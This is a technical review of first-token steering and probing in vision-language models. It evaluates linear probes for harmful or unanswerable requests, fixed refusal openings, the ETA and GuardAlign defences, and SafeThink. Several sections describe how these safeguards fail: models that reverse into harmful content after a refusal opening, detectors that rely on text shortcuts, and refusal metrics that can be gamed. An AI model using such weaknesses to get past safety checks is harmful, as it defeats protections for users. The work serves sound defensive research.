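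Some models start their response with a space or a newline, so "Yes" or "No" comes second. First-token scoring then compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the wrong position, where both are very small. When this happens, the same blank token comes first for almost every image. The developer can add that token to the end of the prompt or read the probabilities at the next position instead.

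A fixed opening can cause a problem if it ends in a space. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, join a space to the word after it, so " knife" is a single token. If the opening already includes the space, the model has to continue with "knife" alone, which is a different and often less familiar token. In 2025, Anthropic avoided this by returning an error for any prefilled opening that ended in a space.

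"Yes", "yes" and " Yes" can be three different tokens, each with its own logit. Suppose their probabilities are 30%, 15% and 5%, while "No" has 40% and "no" has 2%. A scorer that compares only "Yes" and "No" picks "No", 40% to 30%. A scorer that adds up all the forms picks "Yes", 50% to 42%. Greedy decoding would still output "No", because it picks the most probable single token. Researchers need to report which forms they counted and whether they added the probabilities. A bias also needs a separate entry for each form. If a developer bans only "Yes", the model may answer "yes" instead. A change in capitalization with no change in the answer is a sign of this error.

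Logits processors act at every step, as NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* explains, so a developer who wants to bias only the first token has to switch the bias off after it. vLLM's example processor blocks every token except one and doesn't check the step. If the chosen token were "No", the response would be "No" repeated up to the length limit, because the processor also blocks the end token. A small bias left on is harder to notice. Adding 0.5 to the logit for "No" at every step of a caption might produce a few more negative sentences, which a researcher could mistake for an effect of the first token.

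Under greedy decoding, a researcher can test whether a bias meant for the first token also affects later steps. They note the first token that the biased run chose, then run the model again with the bias off and that token supplied as a fixed opening. The two continuations should be identical, apart from small numerical differences. If they aren't, something is still changing the later steps.

In vLLM, a bias can also carry over to someone else's request. The program reuses memory slots for new requests, and vLLM warns that a processor must reset a slot completely each time. Otherwise, a response may change depending on which requests ran before it. A quick check is to run the same image and question alone and then in a batch.

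### The first output token and the first answer token

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the first step of the decoding loop comes long before the first token of the answer. Some chat templates put the marker that opens the reasoning in the prompt, so the first output token is the first token of the reasoning itself. A probe at step 1 still reads the model's state before it has written anything, but changing the token there changes how the reasoning starts rather than how the answer starts.

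On an open model, the developer can wait for the marker that closes the reasoning and intervene on the next token, skipping any newlines. By then, the logits also depend on everything the model wrote while reasoning. If the reasoning in the kitchen example ended with "so there is no knife on the counter", "No" might have a logit 8 points above that of "Yes", so a bias of 0.4 would make no difference under greedy decoding. Forcing "Yes" would still make the answer start with "Yes", but this would contradict the reasoning, and the model might correct it in the next sentence.

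Closed reasoning models don't allow this. GPT-6 Astra accepts images, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as its minimum reasoning effort, so developers can't turn reasoning off. Claude Fable 5.2 automatically determines when and how much it reasons. In October 2025, the Claude models then current still supported prefill, but only with extended thinking off.

Reasoning also breaks the common shortcut of requesting a single token for a yes/no answer. On Claude Fable 5.2, thinking counts towards the length limit, so Anthropic warns that a response with a small limit can end before any visible text appears. Adding "answer directly" to the prompt may not help, because in Anthropic's tests such instructions didn't stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above. An evaluator who counted these empty responses as wrong answers or refusals would be measuring the effect of the length limit.

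## Reading the first-step logits with a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each first-step logit by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For LLaVA, with its 32,000-token vocabulary, the calculation is

s = b + w₁ × logit(1) + w₂ × logit(2) + … + w₃₂₀₀₀ × logit(32,000)

p(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training fits the weights and the constant b to labeled examples and does not change the vision-language model. A developer then flags every request whose p is above some threshold, often 0.5. Suppose someone asks for the brand of the knife in the invented kitchen photograph, which shows no knife. The model may begin with "The" as usual, while words like "Sorry" and "unclear" get slightly higher logits than they would for a sensible question. None of these differences would change the greedy choice, but the probe can add hundreds of them together.

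### The original experiments

Zhao and colleagues developed this approach in a paper at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision. They tested seven models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl, LLaMA-Adapter, MultiModal-GPT and MiniGPT-4. They used the probes to identify unanswerable questions in VizWiz, harmful requests in the extended MM-SafetyBench, and questions with a false premise in the rebuilt MAD-Bench.

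They used three kinds of prompt:

- the benchmark's question with nothing added
- the question plus a hint, such as an instruction to respond "Unanswerable" when the image doesn't provide enough information
- a direct question about the request itself, such as whether it could result in harm

They ran the models on these prompts, saved the first-token logits and fitted a standard logistic regression to them, using the formula above.

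Two of the training sets were small. The safety test set included 1,550 of the 1,680 harmful requests and 1,710 of the 1,800 harmless ones, leaving 130 and 90 for training. The percentages for deceptive questions are consistent with a test set of 900 deceptive and 900 normal questions, which would leave 100 of each for training. With 32,000 weights and about 200 examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, so only its results on new examples show how well it works. The test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, so a good score doesn't show that the probe would work on requests from other sources.

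On the original questions, the probes for LLaVA-1.5 7B reached 83.31% accuracy (90.05% AUC) for unanswerable questions, 90.09% (97.03%) for harmful requests and 92.44% (97.19%) for deceptive questions. The accuracy on unanswerable questions is less impressive than it looks, because labeling every VizWiz question answerable would already be about 68% accurate.

The probe helped most where the model's own answer was useless. When Zhao and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 7B directly whether requests were harmful, the probability of "No" gave an AUC of 44.02%, slightly worse than chance. A probe on all the logits from that same step reached 96.69%, so the full set of logits contained information about harmfulness that the probability of "No" didn't capture.

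The method also worked on Cobra (2024), a 3-billion-parameter model that uses a state space architecture instead of the usual transformer. Its AUC for harmful requests rose from 57.29% to 93.51%. For LLaVA-NeXT 34B (2024), the gain was 62.81 points, but this overstates the probe's benefit. The model's own AUC can't have been above 37.19%, so reversing its answers would have recovered part of the gain.

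### Misses and false alarms

For harmful requests with no added hint, the paper reports an attack success rate of 70.80% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 7.00% for the probe, but these percentages measure different things. The 70.80% comes from GPT-4's judgements of the text that LLaVA wrote, while the 7.00% is the share of harmful requests that the probe failed to flag. The rate of harmful text after steering could be higher or lower than 7.00%, because a model may still write something harmful after a flag has triggered a fixed opening, and it may refuse a request that the probe missed.

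The miss rate also excludes false alarms, but we can estimate them from the accuracy. An accuracy of 90.09% on 3,260 requests means about 323 errors. The probe missed 7.00% of the 1,550 harmful requests, or about 108. The other 215 or so errors must be harmless requests that the probe flagged, which is about 12.5% of the 1,710 harmless requests.

Nearly half of the test set was harmful, but attacks presumably make up a much smaller share of the requests most services receive. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks and both error rates stayed the same, the results would be as follows.

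| Arithmetic from the published rates | Attacks | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 93 | about 1,240 |
| Not flagged | 7 | about 8,660 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

About 93% of the flags would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 12.5% to about 0.9% for even half of the flags to be real attacks at the same catch rate. A developer can lower it by raising the threshold, but the probe then misses more attacks. The AUC of 97.03% doesn't show how many more, because it summarizes performance over all thresholds. For this use, a developer needs to know the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

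How bad this is depends on what happens to flagged requests. Refusing 1,240 safe requests to stop 93 attacks would make most services worse, but sending all 1,333 requests to a slower, better safety check could be reasonable.

### Which token, layer and numbers to use

Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on the logits of later tokens. Performance declined gradually from the first token to the third, which they interpret as the model losing information as it writes. The end token was an exception and did nearly as well as the first, probably because the model has to take the whole question and answer into account to determine whether the response is complete. By then, though, the model has already written any harmful content.

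In LLaVA-1.5 7B, hidden states carried little information about answerability in the early layers and became about as useful as the first-step logits after about ten layers. At the last input token, the middle layers did better than the logits, while the last layer was usually about equal to them.

Probes on the logits and on the last layer perform almost equally well because every linear probe on the logits is also a linear probe on the normalized final hidden state. The model computes its logits by multiplying that normalized state, h, by a fixed matrix W. A probe with weights w therefore computes w · (Wh) = (Wᵀw) · h. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, h has 4,096 numbers, while the logits have 32,000. The logits may be easier to obtain, but they contain no information beyond what is in h.

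Later work also found that the middle layers often work best. *CLOSE* (2026) scores each object when a caption mentions it. On every model in the study, both this method and a probe trained on labels did best at about 40% to 60% of the model's depth. These results concern words inside a caption, so they support the first-step result only indirectly.

Probes on log-probabilities gave nearly the same results as probes on logits, but probes on probabilities did much worse. This is because log-probabilities preserve the gaps between logits, while probabilities shrink nearly all of them to almost nothing. Suppose that "The" has a logit of 14 and nearly all the probability, while "dog" has a logit of 1.2 and "cat" has −0.5. The log-probabilities of "dog" and "cat" still differ by 1.7, but their probabilities are about 3 in a million and 0.5 in a million, which are both practically zero to a linear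 probe.

### Other tasks and fine-tuning

On POPE, a probe trained on 1,000 images raised LLaVA's accuracy from 87.03% to 90.20% on the random split and from 83.67% to 85.33% on the adversarial split. A probe trained on only 100 images lowered accuracy on the adversarial split to 82.77%.

Part of the gain on the random split looks like a correction for LLaVA's bias toward "No". Half of the objects were present, but the accuracy and F1 scores imply that LLaVA answered "Yes" to about 39% of the questions and the probe to about 45%. The probe recognized more of the present objects (85% against 76%) but also answered "Yes" for about twice as many absent ones. Adding a constant to the "Yes" logit might have achieved some of this, so a new study should compare the probe with that adjustment.

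Zhao and colleagues also compared the probes with two modified versions of LLaVA, one fine-tuned on the probes' training examples and the other retrained with those examples mixed into its original instruction data. Both versions improved on the original LLaVA, but the probes did better on every task except predicting whether the model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each one specialized in a single task while the fine-tuned model had to learn six at once. Still, a probe trains faster, and it can't damage the model's other abilities because it is separate from the model.

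### The text-only shortcut

The main objection to these results comes from a control in the same paper. Zhao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's vector for the image, its vector for the text, or both.

| AUC | Unanswerable | Harmful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image only | 80.03% | 85.66% | 49.79% |
| CLIP, text only | 71.64% | 95.76% | 92.10% |
| CLIP, both | 86.19% | 95.29% | 91.21% |
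| LLaVA-1.5 7B, first-step logits | 90.05% | 97.03% | 97.19% |

For harmful requests, a classifier given only the text scores within 1.3 points of the probe. It missed slightly fewer attacks (6.35% against 7.00%), and its accuracy of 89.82% implies a false-alarm rate of about 13.7%, close to the probe's 12.5%. A developer could therefore block these particular attacks about as well without running LLaVA.

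A classifier that saw only the text scored 92.10% on deceptive questions, even though nobody can know whether "What are the three cats doing?" has a false premise without seeing how many cats are in the picture. The deceptive and normal questions probably differ in style. The researchers had a language model write the normal questions from image captions, using a prompt with its own examples and a rule against starting with "is" or "are".

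Zhao and colleagues accept much of this objection. They checked the data by hand and found that the attacks often contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace" and "discreetly", which the ordinary requests lacked, and that the attack images tended to be darker and gloomier. They conclude that the datasets may be much easier than expected. They also suggest that most of the hidden knowledge in the logits comes from CLIP, and that LLaVA adds better language understanding.

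That suggestion can explain the results for images, because LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. It doesn't explain the results for text, because LLaVA has no CLIP text encoder. The high scores from text alone probably come from the wording of the datasets. The evidence that LLaVA's logits add information is strongest for deceptive questions, where the probe beat the better CLIP classifier by about 5 points, and weakest for harmful requests.

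To fix this, they propose collecting pairs of similar questions about the same image, one answerable and one not. For the kitchen photograph, these could be "What colour is the kettle?" and "What colour is the knife?" If another photograph showed a knife but no kettle, the correct labels would swap, so neither the text nor the image would be enough on its own to determine the label.

Datasets like this would also help show whether a probe works beyond its training data. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that, in text-only models, the strongest competing detector was slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, but a single direction in the model's hidden states generalized better to other datasets. A small lead on one benchmark is therefore a poor reason to prefer a detector.

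*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that first-step logits contain real visual information. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), Llama-3.2-11B (2024) and LLaVA-1.6 7B (2024) whether a particular object was in an image and told them to reply in one word. The images were photographs and 2,400 computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. The researchers trained linear probes on the highest first-step logits, keeping all questions about the same image together in either the training set or the test set.

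The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly contained information that affects the answer, such as whether noise had corrupted the image. Larger sets of logits contained details that weren't in the question. After a question about a blue sphere, for example, a probe could reliably predict whether the sphere was metal or rubber. The words "blue sphere" don't specify the material, so this information must have come from the image.

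Fedzechkina and colleagues treat this as a privacy risk, since a service that returns logits could leak details of an image. For steering, it means that a probe can read visual information from the logits. That information may not include a judgement about harm or missing evidence, and the model may not use it when writing its answer.

### Newer models, before the first token

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Its probes were small three-layer neural networks rather than linear classifiers, and they used hidden states, not logits, from the pass over the image and question. The probes predicted whether the model's answer would contain a hallucination. GPT-4 labeled each answer by comparing it with the correct one, and it agreed with three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200.

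They took vectors from the image encoder, the language model's last image token, and the last token of the question. The final-layer vector at the last question token is the closest equivalent to the first-step logits.

| AUC for predicting a hallucination | Image encoder | Last image token, final layer | Last question token, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 67.4% | 59.6% | 93.5% |
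| Molmo 7B | 68.3% | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 78.7% | 66.8% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4-VL 5.6B | 61.7% | 77.4% | 90.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 61.1% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 72.4% | 68.9% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 77.0% | 73.8% | 89.6% |
| FastVLM 7B | 68.3% | 70.3% | 61.4% |

The average in the last column is 87.3%, although the paper's text gives 89.0%. (The paper also calls the LLaVA model LLaVA-1.5 in some places.) The result held for every model except FastVLM, one of the eight tested, so it may not hold for other models. The best layer also varied by model. Gemma-3 improved up to its last layer, while Molmo did best halfway through, at 93.7%.

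Kogilathota and colleagues interpret the jump between the last image token and the last question token as evidence that the signal appears once the model has combined the image with the text. But the question alone could produce the same jump. They tested vectors that contain only the image, but not a classifier that sees only the question, a control that did very well on harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2 and Phi-4-VL, the last question token already gave an AUC of about 86% at the earliest layer tested, where the model has had little chance to reason about the image.

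The mixture of benchmarks makes this more of a concern. Models hallucinated on 46.9% of the questions about video and time but only 7.1% of those about attributes, so a probe could get some of its score by detecting the type of question. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average AUC within the attributes domain was still 86.3%. It was lower within knowledge and identity, at 69.4%, and within video and time, at 45.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

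An appendix reports what would happen if a system refused every question the probe flagged. For Molmo, which hallucinated on roughly one question in eight, the probe caught 80.1% of the hallucinations, and 54.2% of its flags were correct. These rates imply that out of 1,000 questions, the system would refuse about 185, of which 100 would have led to hallucinations and 85 to acceptable answers. Among the 815 it answered, the hallucination rate would be about 3%, down from 12.5% across all questions.

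That trade-off might be worthwhile in medicine but not in a shopping app. Kogilathota and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to measure the result, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results on new data. They also mention sending risky questions to a stronger model instead of refusing them. The probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, which they say is under 1% of the time a full response takes.

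### Detectors that ignore the image

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) shows how a detector can score well without using the image. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested seven methods of detecting hallucinated objects in captions, two using only the output logits and five using attention patterns or hidden states. They ran the tests on 5,000 COCO images and six models, including LLaVA-1.5 (2023), Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) and Gemma-4-E4B.

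They compared these methods with a trivial rule that the later an object appears in the caption, the more likely it is to be a hallucination. The rule got an average AUC of 79.7%, and the best of the seven methods got 81.3%. On LLaVA-1.5 13B, dividing the object's position by the caption's length gave an AUC of 84.6%, higher than every method tested.

Chen and colleagues then gave the models a blank grey image and kept the original caption. A detector that depended on the image should have dropped to chance, but on LLaVA-1.5 13B the performance of the two attention-based methods hardly changed. Both fell close to chance when the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. With that prompt, hallucinations came earlier in the caption, so the methods could no longer detect them by position.

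The study scored objects inside captions and did not include trained probes, so it applies to first-step probes only by analogy. A first-step probe always reads the same position, so it can't use position as a shortcut, but it can use the question's topic, length or phrasing. Researchers can adapt both of the study's checks to test for this, by training a classifier on the question alone and by running the finished probe on the same questions with a blank image. If a probe for unanswerable questions gives the same results with and without the photograph, it isn't detecting missing visual evidence.

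### When refusal depends on the instructions

Another study from the same month raises a problem with the labels. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (all 2025) 900 questions about 176 images. None of the questions had an answer in the image. The researchers kept the images and questions the same and varied the instructions. One version asked the model to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence.

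| Share of questions refused | No instruction | Instruction before the question | Instruction after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 79.9% |

The images contained the same amount of evidence in every column. Refusal is therefore a poor label for whether a model has recognized that evidence is missing. A probe trained on refusals would partly learn how a model responds to a particular instruction. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by taking their labels from the benchmarks rather than the models' behaviour. But an instruction that changes so many responses probably changes the first-step logits too, so a developer who edits the system prompt should test the probe again.

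Suresh and colleagues also tested whether the model's state at the end of the input can influence refusal, which a probe alone can't show. They averaged the hidden states at the last input token for questions the model had refused, and subtracted the average for questions it had answered. Then they added a multiple of the difference to the model's hidden states while it responded to new questions. The refusal rate rose by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points in all 21 combinations of model and instructions. A random direction and one computed from shuffled labels produced no clear increase in the two conditions where the researchers tried them.

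This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but the intervention continued at every later token, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the first step. The test for false refusals was also easy. The steered models refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, but such requests hardly resemble unanswerable questions. A harder and more useful test would be to ask "What colour is the kettle?" about a photograph that shows one.

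## Replacing the first token with a fixed opening

When a probe flags a request, the most direct intervention is to write the first words of the response and let the model continue.

### The procedure

1. **Decide whether to intervene.** The decision can come from a probe on the first-step logits, a separate safety classifier, or a check on a draft response. A developer can also skip this step and use the same opening every time.
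2. **Choose the opening.** It can be an explicit refusal, such as "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because", or something that leaves the model free to answer, such as "As an AI assistant,".
3. **Insert it.** The software discards the first token the model would have produced and puts the opening at the start of the model's turn.
4. **Let the model continue.** The model processes the image, the prompt and the opening, then generates the next token as usual.
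5. **Check the whole response.** If the text after the opening fails the check, the software can generate again or return a standard refusal.

Inserting a fixed opening works even when the model assigns it a very low probability. If a model would start one in ten thousand responses with "Sorry", inserting the word makes every response start with it.

### Openings that end in "because"

Zhao and colleagues wrote a template for each of their three main tasks. When the probe flags a request as unanswerable, harmful or deceptive, the software inserts an opening that starts with "Sorry", states the probe's result and ends with "because". For tasks with short answers, such as yes/no questions, the software can return the probe's answer directly and skip the continuation.

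Because the opening ends with "because", the model has to give a reason to complete the sentence. The probe passes on only a verdict, so the model has to come up with a reason that fits it. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this after a wrong "Yes" or "No". If the probe wrongly flags "How do I descale this kettle?" as harmful, the model has to explain why descaling a kettle is dangerous, and its explanation may well sound convincing.

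The paper prints three examples of steered responses, all from 2023 models, and each one has a problem.

- A user asked LLaVA whom a piece of mail was for and where it came from. After the opening, LLaVA guessed that a postal service or a company had sent the letter, and that the person holding it was probably the recipient. It ended by saying that the image alone didn't show where the sender was. The response accepts that the question is unanswerable and still speculates about the answer.
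- An attacker gave InstructBLIP an image containing the name of a cyber-espionage activity and asked for the steps. The model said that sharing them would be illegal and unethical, then gave general tips for doing it.
- A user asked MiniGPT-4 for the colour of "the green teddy bears" on a sled, a question with a false premise. The model said it couldn't answer because it had not received an image, which was wrong.

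Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problems in the last two examples and present the templates as one possible use of the probe. They give no success rate for the steered text and don't compare it with standard decoding.

### ETA: an opening followed by sentence selection

*ETA* ("Evaluating Then Aligning"; Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) provides the most detailed test of a fixed opening. Its method intervenes only when two evaluators both detect a problem.

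The image evaluator uses CLIP to compare the picture with a sentence describing unsafe, violent, illegal or similar content. It flags the picture if the similarity is at least 0.16. The response evaluator needs a complete draft, so the vision-language model first answers the request as usual. A reward model, a separate language model trained to score text by human preferences, then rates the draft for safety. Its input includes neither the image nor the user's actual question. The evaluator flags any draft that scores 0.06 or less.

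If either evaluator finds no problem, the user gets the draft unchanged. If both flag the request, the software discards the draft and starts a new response with "As an AI assistant,". The model generates five candidates for the first sentence, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. It does the same for each later sentence until the response ends. The score for sentence number i is

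score = reward(response so far) + (1/i) × CLIP similarity(image, sentence i)

For the first sentence, the software considers only the reward. From the second sentence on, it also uses the CLIP term, which favours sentences that relate to the picture but carries less weight as the response continues.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model has refused in its first sentence and is now choosing its second from five candidates. One candidate starts to give the harmful instructions and has a reward of 0.04 and a CLIP similarity of 0.24, so its score is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.16. Another offers safe advice and has a reward of 0.11 and a similarity of 0.20, so it scores 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.21 and wins. But the software always keeps one of the five candidates, even if all of them are harmful.

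Ding and colleagues think an opening can help because the language model inside a vision-language model learned to refuse harmful text, but image vectors are unlike any text it saw in training. To test this, they replaced each image vector with the vector of the nearest word. The unsafe-response rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) fell from 46.04% to 39.25%, and that of the 13B version from 40.75% to 24.91%. This fits their explanation, but the replacement also destroys much of the picture, so the rates may have fallen partly because the models couldn't see the harmful images clearly.

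### How much of the improvement comes from the opening

Ding and colleagues tested the parts of ETA separately on SPA-VL, a safety dataset whose test set has 265 harmful requests. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | Unsafe responses | Unsafe rate | Helpfulness score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 122 | 46.04% | 7.64 |
| Sentence selection only | 85 | 32.08% | 8.10 |
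| Opening only | 82 | 30.94% | 8.25 |
| Opening, selection for safety only | 44 | 16.60% | 8.38 |
| Full ETA | 45 | 16.98% | 8.50 |

The four-word opening alone prevented 40 unsafe responses, and selection alone prevented 37. Together they prevented 77 or 78, so their effects added up. The opening therefore accounts for about half of ETA's improvement, but on its own it left almost a third of the responses unsafe. Adding the CLIP term changed the count by one response, too few to show any effect on safety.

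These rates come from a language model trained to judge whether responses are safe. Ding and colleagues also report an attack success rate based on text matching, which counts an attack as failed if the response contains any phrase from a list of typical refusals. This measure is seriously flawed because the list includes "as an ai". Assuming the matching ignores capital letters, every response with ETA's opening counts as safe, whatever comes after it.

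On the SPA-VL requests, this attack success rate fell from 72.45% to 38.87%. If the opening always counts as a refusal, the remaining 38.87% of responses lacked it, so ETA intervened on at most about 61% of the harmful requests. Ding and colleagues consider text matching less accurate and report it only in an appendix.

**Helpfulness.** GPT-4-Turbo gave the scores in the table and was told to rate harmlessness together with helpfulness and detail, so a higher score may partly reflect safer responses. In a direct comparison on SPA-VL's helpfulness questions, ETA won or tied 96.6% of the time against unmodified LLaVA-1.5 7B. That figure is hard to interpret because ETA returns the model's own draft unless both evaluators flag it, and returning the draft should normally produce a tie.

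Accuracy on ordinary visual questions hardly changed. It stayed at 78.51% on the VQAv2 benchmark and fell from 58.20% to 58.15% on TextVQA, which contains questions about text in images. This is mainly because the evaluators rarely intervened on ordinary questions, so the results don't show that the opening is harmless when they do.

**Time.** On two ordinary benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5 7B took 0.23 and 0.22 seconds per response, and ETA added 0.05 and 0.14 seconds. For InternVL-Chat-1.0 7B (2023), it added 0.12 and 0.09 seconds. These tests don't measure how long a flagged request takes. For a flagged request, the model writes a full draft, then five versions of every sentence in the new response. If the new response is as long as the draft, the model generates about six times as many tokens as it would for the draft alone, although it can produce the five versions in parallel. The service also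 has to run an 8-billion-parameter reward model alongside a vision-language model of about the same size. Users can't see the response as the model writes it, because the draft has to be complete before ETA checks it.

### Reversal after a fixed opening

A model that starts with a refusal can still comply a sentence later. Ding and colleagues report that this happened for a significant portion of the flagged requests when they used the fixed opening without sentence selection. In both of their printed examples, LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote that it couldn't condone illegal activities, then began the next sentence with "However" and gave the harmful content. They don't report how many of the 82 unsafe responses followed this pattern.

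Selection can catch these reversals because it compares alternatives at the point where the model changes course. On the same two requests, the full method produced refusals that continued to the end of the response.

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, tried to prevent reversals by strengthening the safety wording's influence instead. They found that LLaVA's attention to this wording decreased from layer to layer, and suggest that the safety signal fades as a result. Their method raises the attention scores between the user's question and the safety wording in the middle layers. It also uses CLIP to find the parts of the image that most resemble unsafe content and blacks them out.

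| Unsafe rate on SPA-VL | No intervention | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | 46.04% | 16.98% | 10.31% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B (2023) | 40.75% | 15.09% | 11.36% |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0 7B (2023) | 46.79% | 16.98% | 12.58% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 7B (2024) | 27.55% | 13.96% | 8.26% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B (2024) | 23.02% | 11.32% | 8.92% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B (2024) | 15.85% | 6.79% | 5.21% |
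| Llama-3.2 11B (2024) | 7.17% | 2.64% | 1.25% |

GuardAlign did better than ETA on every model, but this is weak evidence about fixed openings. Zhu and colleagues add their safety wording to the prompt, while ETA writes it into the response. GuardAlign also blacks out parts of the image, which could account for some of the gain. Zhu and colleagues most likely copied the ETA figures from the original paper and didn't run the two methods side by side. The figures match to two decimal places on all seven models, and ETA samples its candidates at random, so a new run would probably have given slightly different results.

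The attention measurement also doesn't fully explain the reversals. It shows a decline across layers within the computation of a single token, but a reversal happens several sentences into the response. Linking the two would require showing that attention to the safety wording falls as the response gets longer, and that it is lower in the responses that reverse.

The newer models were also much safer to begin with. Llama-3.2 gave about 19 unsafe responses to the 265 requests without ETA and about 7 with it. Ding and colleagues didn't test the opening alone on this model, so how much the opening contributed to the improvement is unknown.

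### Models that notice text written for them

A newer study, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), looked at reversals in language models in general, using text-only questions. It tested whether a model can tell that someone else wrote part of its response, and whether it goes along with that text. The study used harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, so that ordinary refusals wouldn't confound the results.

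For each model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the same preference in all seven wordings. They then started its response with 15 to 30 words favouring the other option, cut off mid-sentence, and let it continue. Another model judged whether the finished response still supported the inserted preference. Afterwards, they asked the tested model whether it had written the whole response itself.

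Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) recognized the inserted opening but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its original preference without reporting the insertion. In the main preference test, it identified at most 35% of the inserted texts, so it must have followed these openings at least 80% of the time. It detected far more elsewhere in the study, flagging 88% of conversations in which the inserted turns described misaligned actions and, with the most effective prompting, 95% of inserted reasoning. The open models in the study, including Gemma 3 27B (2025), almost never identified inserted text and usually followed it.

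Claude models were much more likely to notice inserted text when another model had reworded it, but the rewording had little effect on whether they reversed. In all eight models, reversals depended mainly on whether the opening went against the model's usual preference. Making an opening sound more like the model's own writing may therefore stop the model from noticing it without making the model more likely to follow it.

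This could help explain the reversals that Ding and colleagues saw. LLaVA-1.5 would have answered many of the harmful requests, so an opening that leads to a refusal goes against its usual behaviour. But a preference about games is very different from a safety decision, and the games study included no images, so the explanation needs to be tested directly on vision-language models.

The study also shows why a model's failure to object isn't evidence that it accepted the opening. When Wang and colleagues replaced earlier turns in a conversation and asked the models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever objected unprompted. To measure how often an opening fails, a developer should compare the model's final answers with the answers it gives without the opening.

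### Steering the reasoning instead of the answer

A reasoning model may complete a harmful plan before it begins its answer. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SafeThink, a method that intervenes in the reasoning. A reward model scores each reasoning step for safety from −1 to 1. If the score is below zero, the software rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model write the step again.

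The paper evaluates SafeThink on six open models that reason about images. One of them, R1-Onevision (2025), is Qwen2.5-VL (2025) with extra training in reasoning. That training had raised the attack success rate on Hades, a set of image-based attacks, from 19.13% to 69.07%. SafeThink lowered it to 5.65%. On another set of attacks, SafeThink lowered the rate for LlamaV-o1 (2025) from 63.33% to 5.74%. The paper also reports that accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, went from 65.20% to 65.00%.

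Ghosal and colleagues then limited the intervention to the first few reasoning steps. In three models, each tested on a different set of attacks, intervening in only the first one to three steps usually reduced the attack success rate to a low level. This supports the idea that early text shapes what follows. However, a reasoning step is much longer than a token, and the phrase can come after the model has already written some reasoning. The results are therefore evidence for intervening early, not for changing only the first output token.

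In another experiment, they had three models generate up to 20 versions of the next reasoning step without the inserted phrase and kept the safest. Even that version stayed below the safety threshold. With the phrase, two versions were enough to exceed it. Selection can only choose among the candidates a model produces, and under these attacks the models produced almost no safe ones until the phrase changed the context. In ETA, selection without the opening did prevent 37 unsafe responses, so LLaVA-1.5 must have produced some safe candidates on its own. How much an opening adds to selection probably depends on how rare safe candidates are.

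### Refusals, neutral openings and safety wording

Ding and colleagues compared the opening "As an AI assistant," with two outright refusals, "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". They ran the full method on LLaVA-1.5 7B with each opening but showed the results for only two requests and gave no rates.

One request was about how a thief would defeat car alarms. When the response opened with "I cannot", the model declined to give specific methods, then described tactics that thieves might use. With "I'm sorry", it refused and encouraged lawful behaviour. With "As an AI assistant,", it refused, then gave advice on protecting a car from theft. The other request was for a way to spread disinformation and hatred, and the model refused it with all three openings.

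Ding and colleagues conclude that "As an AI assistant," leads to more helpful responses. This is plausible because the phrase can lead into a refusal, a warning or a normal answer, while "I cannot" has to continue as a refusal. But two requests are too few to establish which opening is safest. The car alarm example shows that a more explicit refusal doesn't guarantee a safer response, even with sentence selection.

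Ghosal and colleagues tested SafeThink's phrases more systematically, but only for use inside the reasoning. They had GPT-4 write short phrases that might redirect unsafe reasoning, then measured how safe the next steps were and how far each phrase changed the model's usual distribution. Phrases that didn't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", did not reach the threshold. Versions with the word "safely" reached it consistently, and "Wait, think safely" had the highest safety score with only a small change in the distribution.

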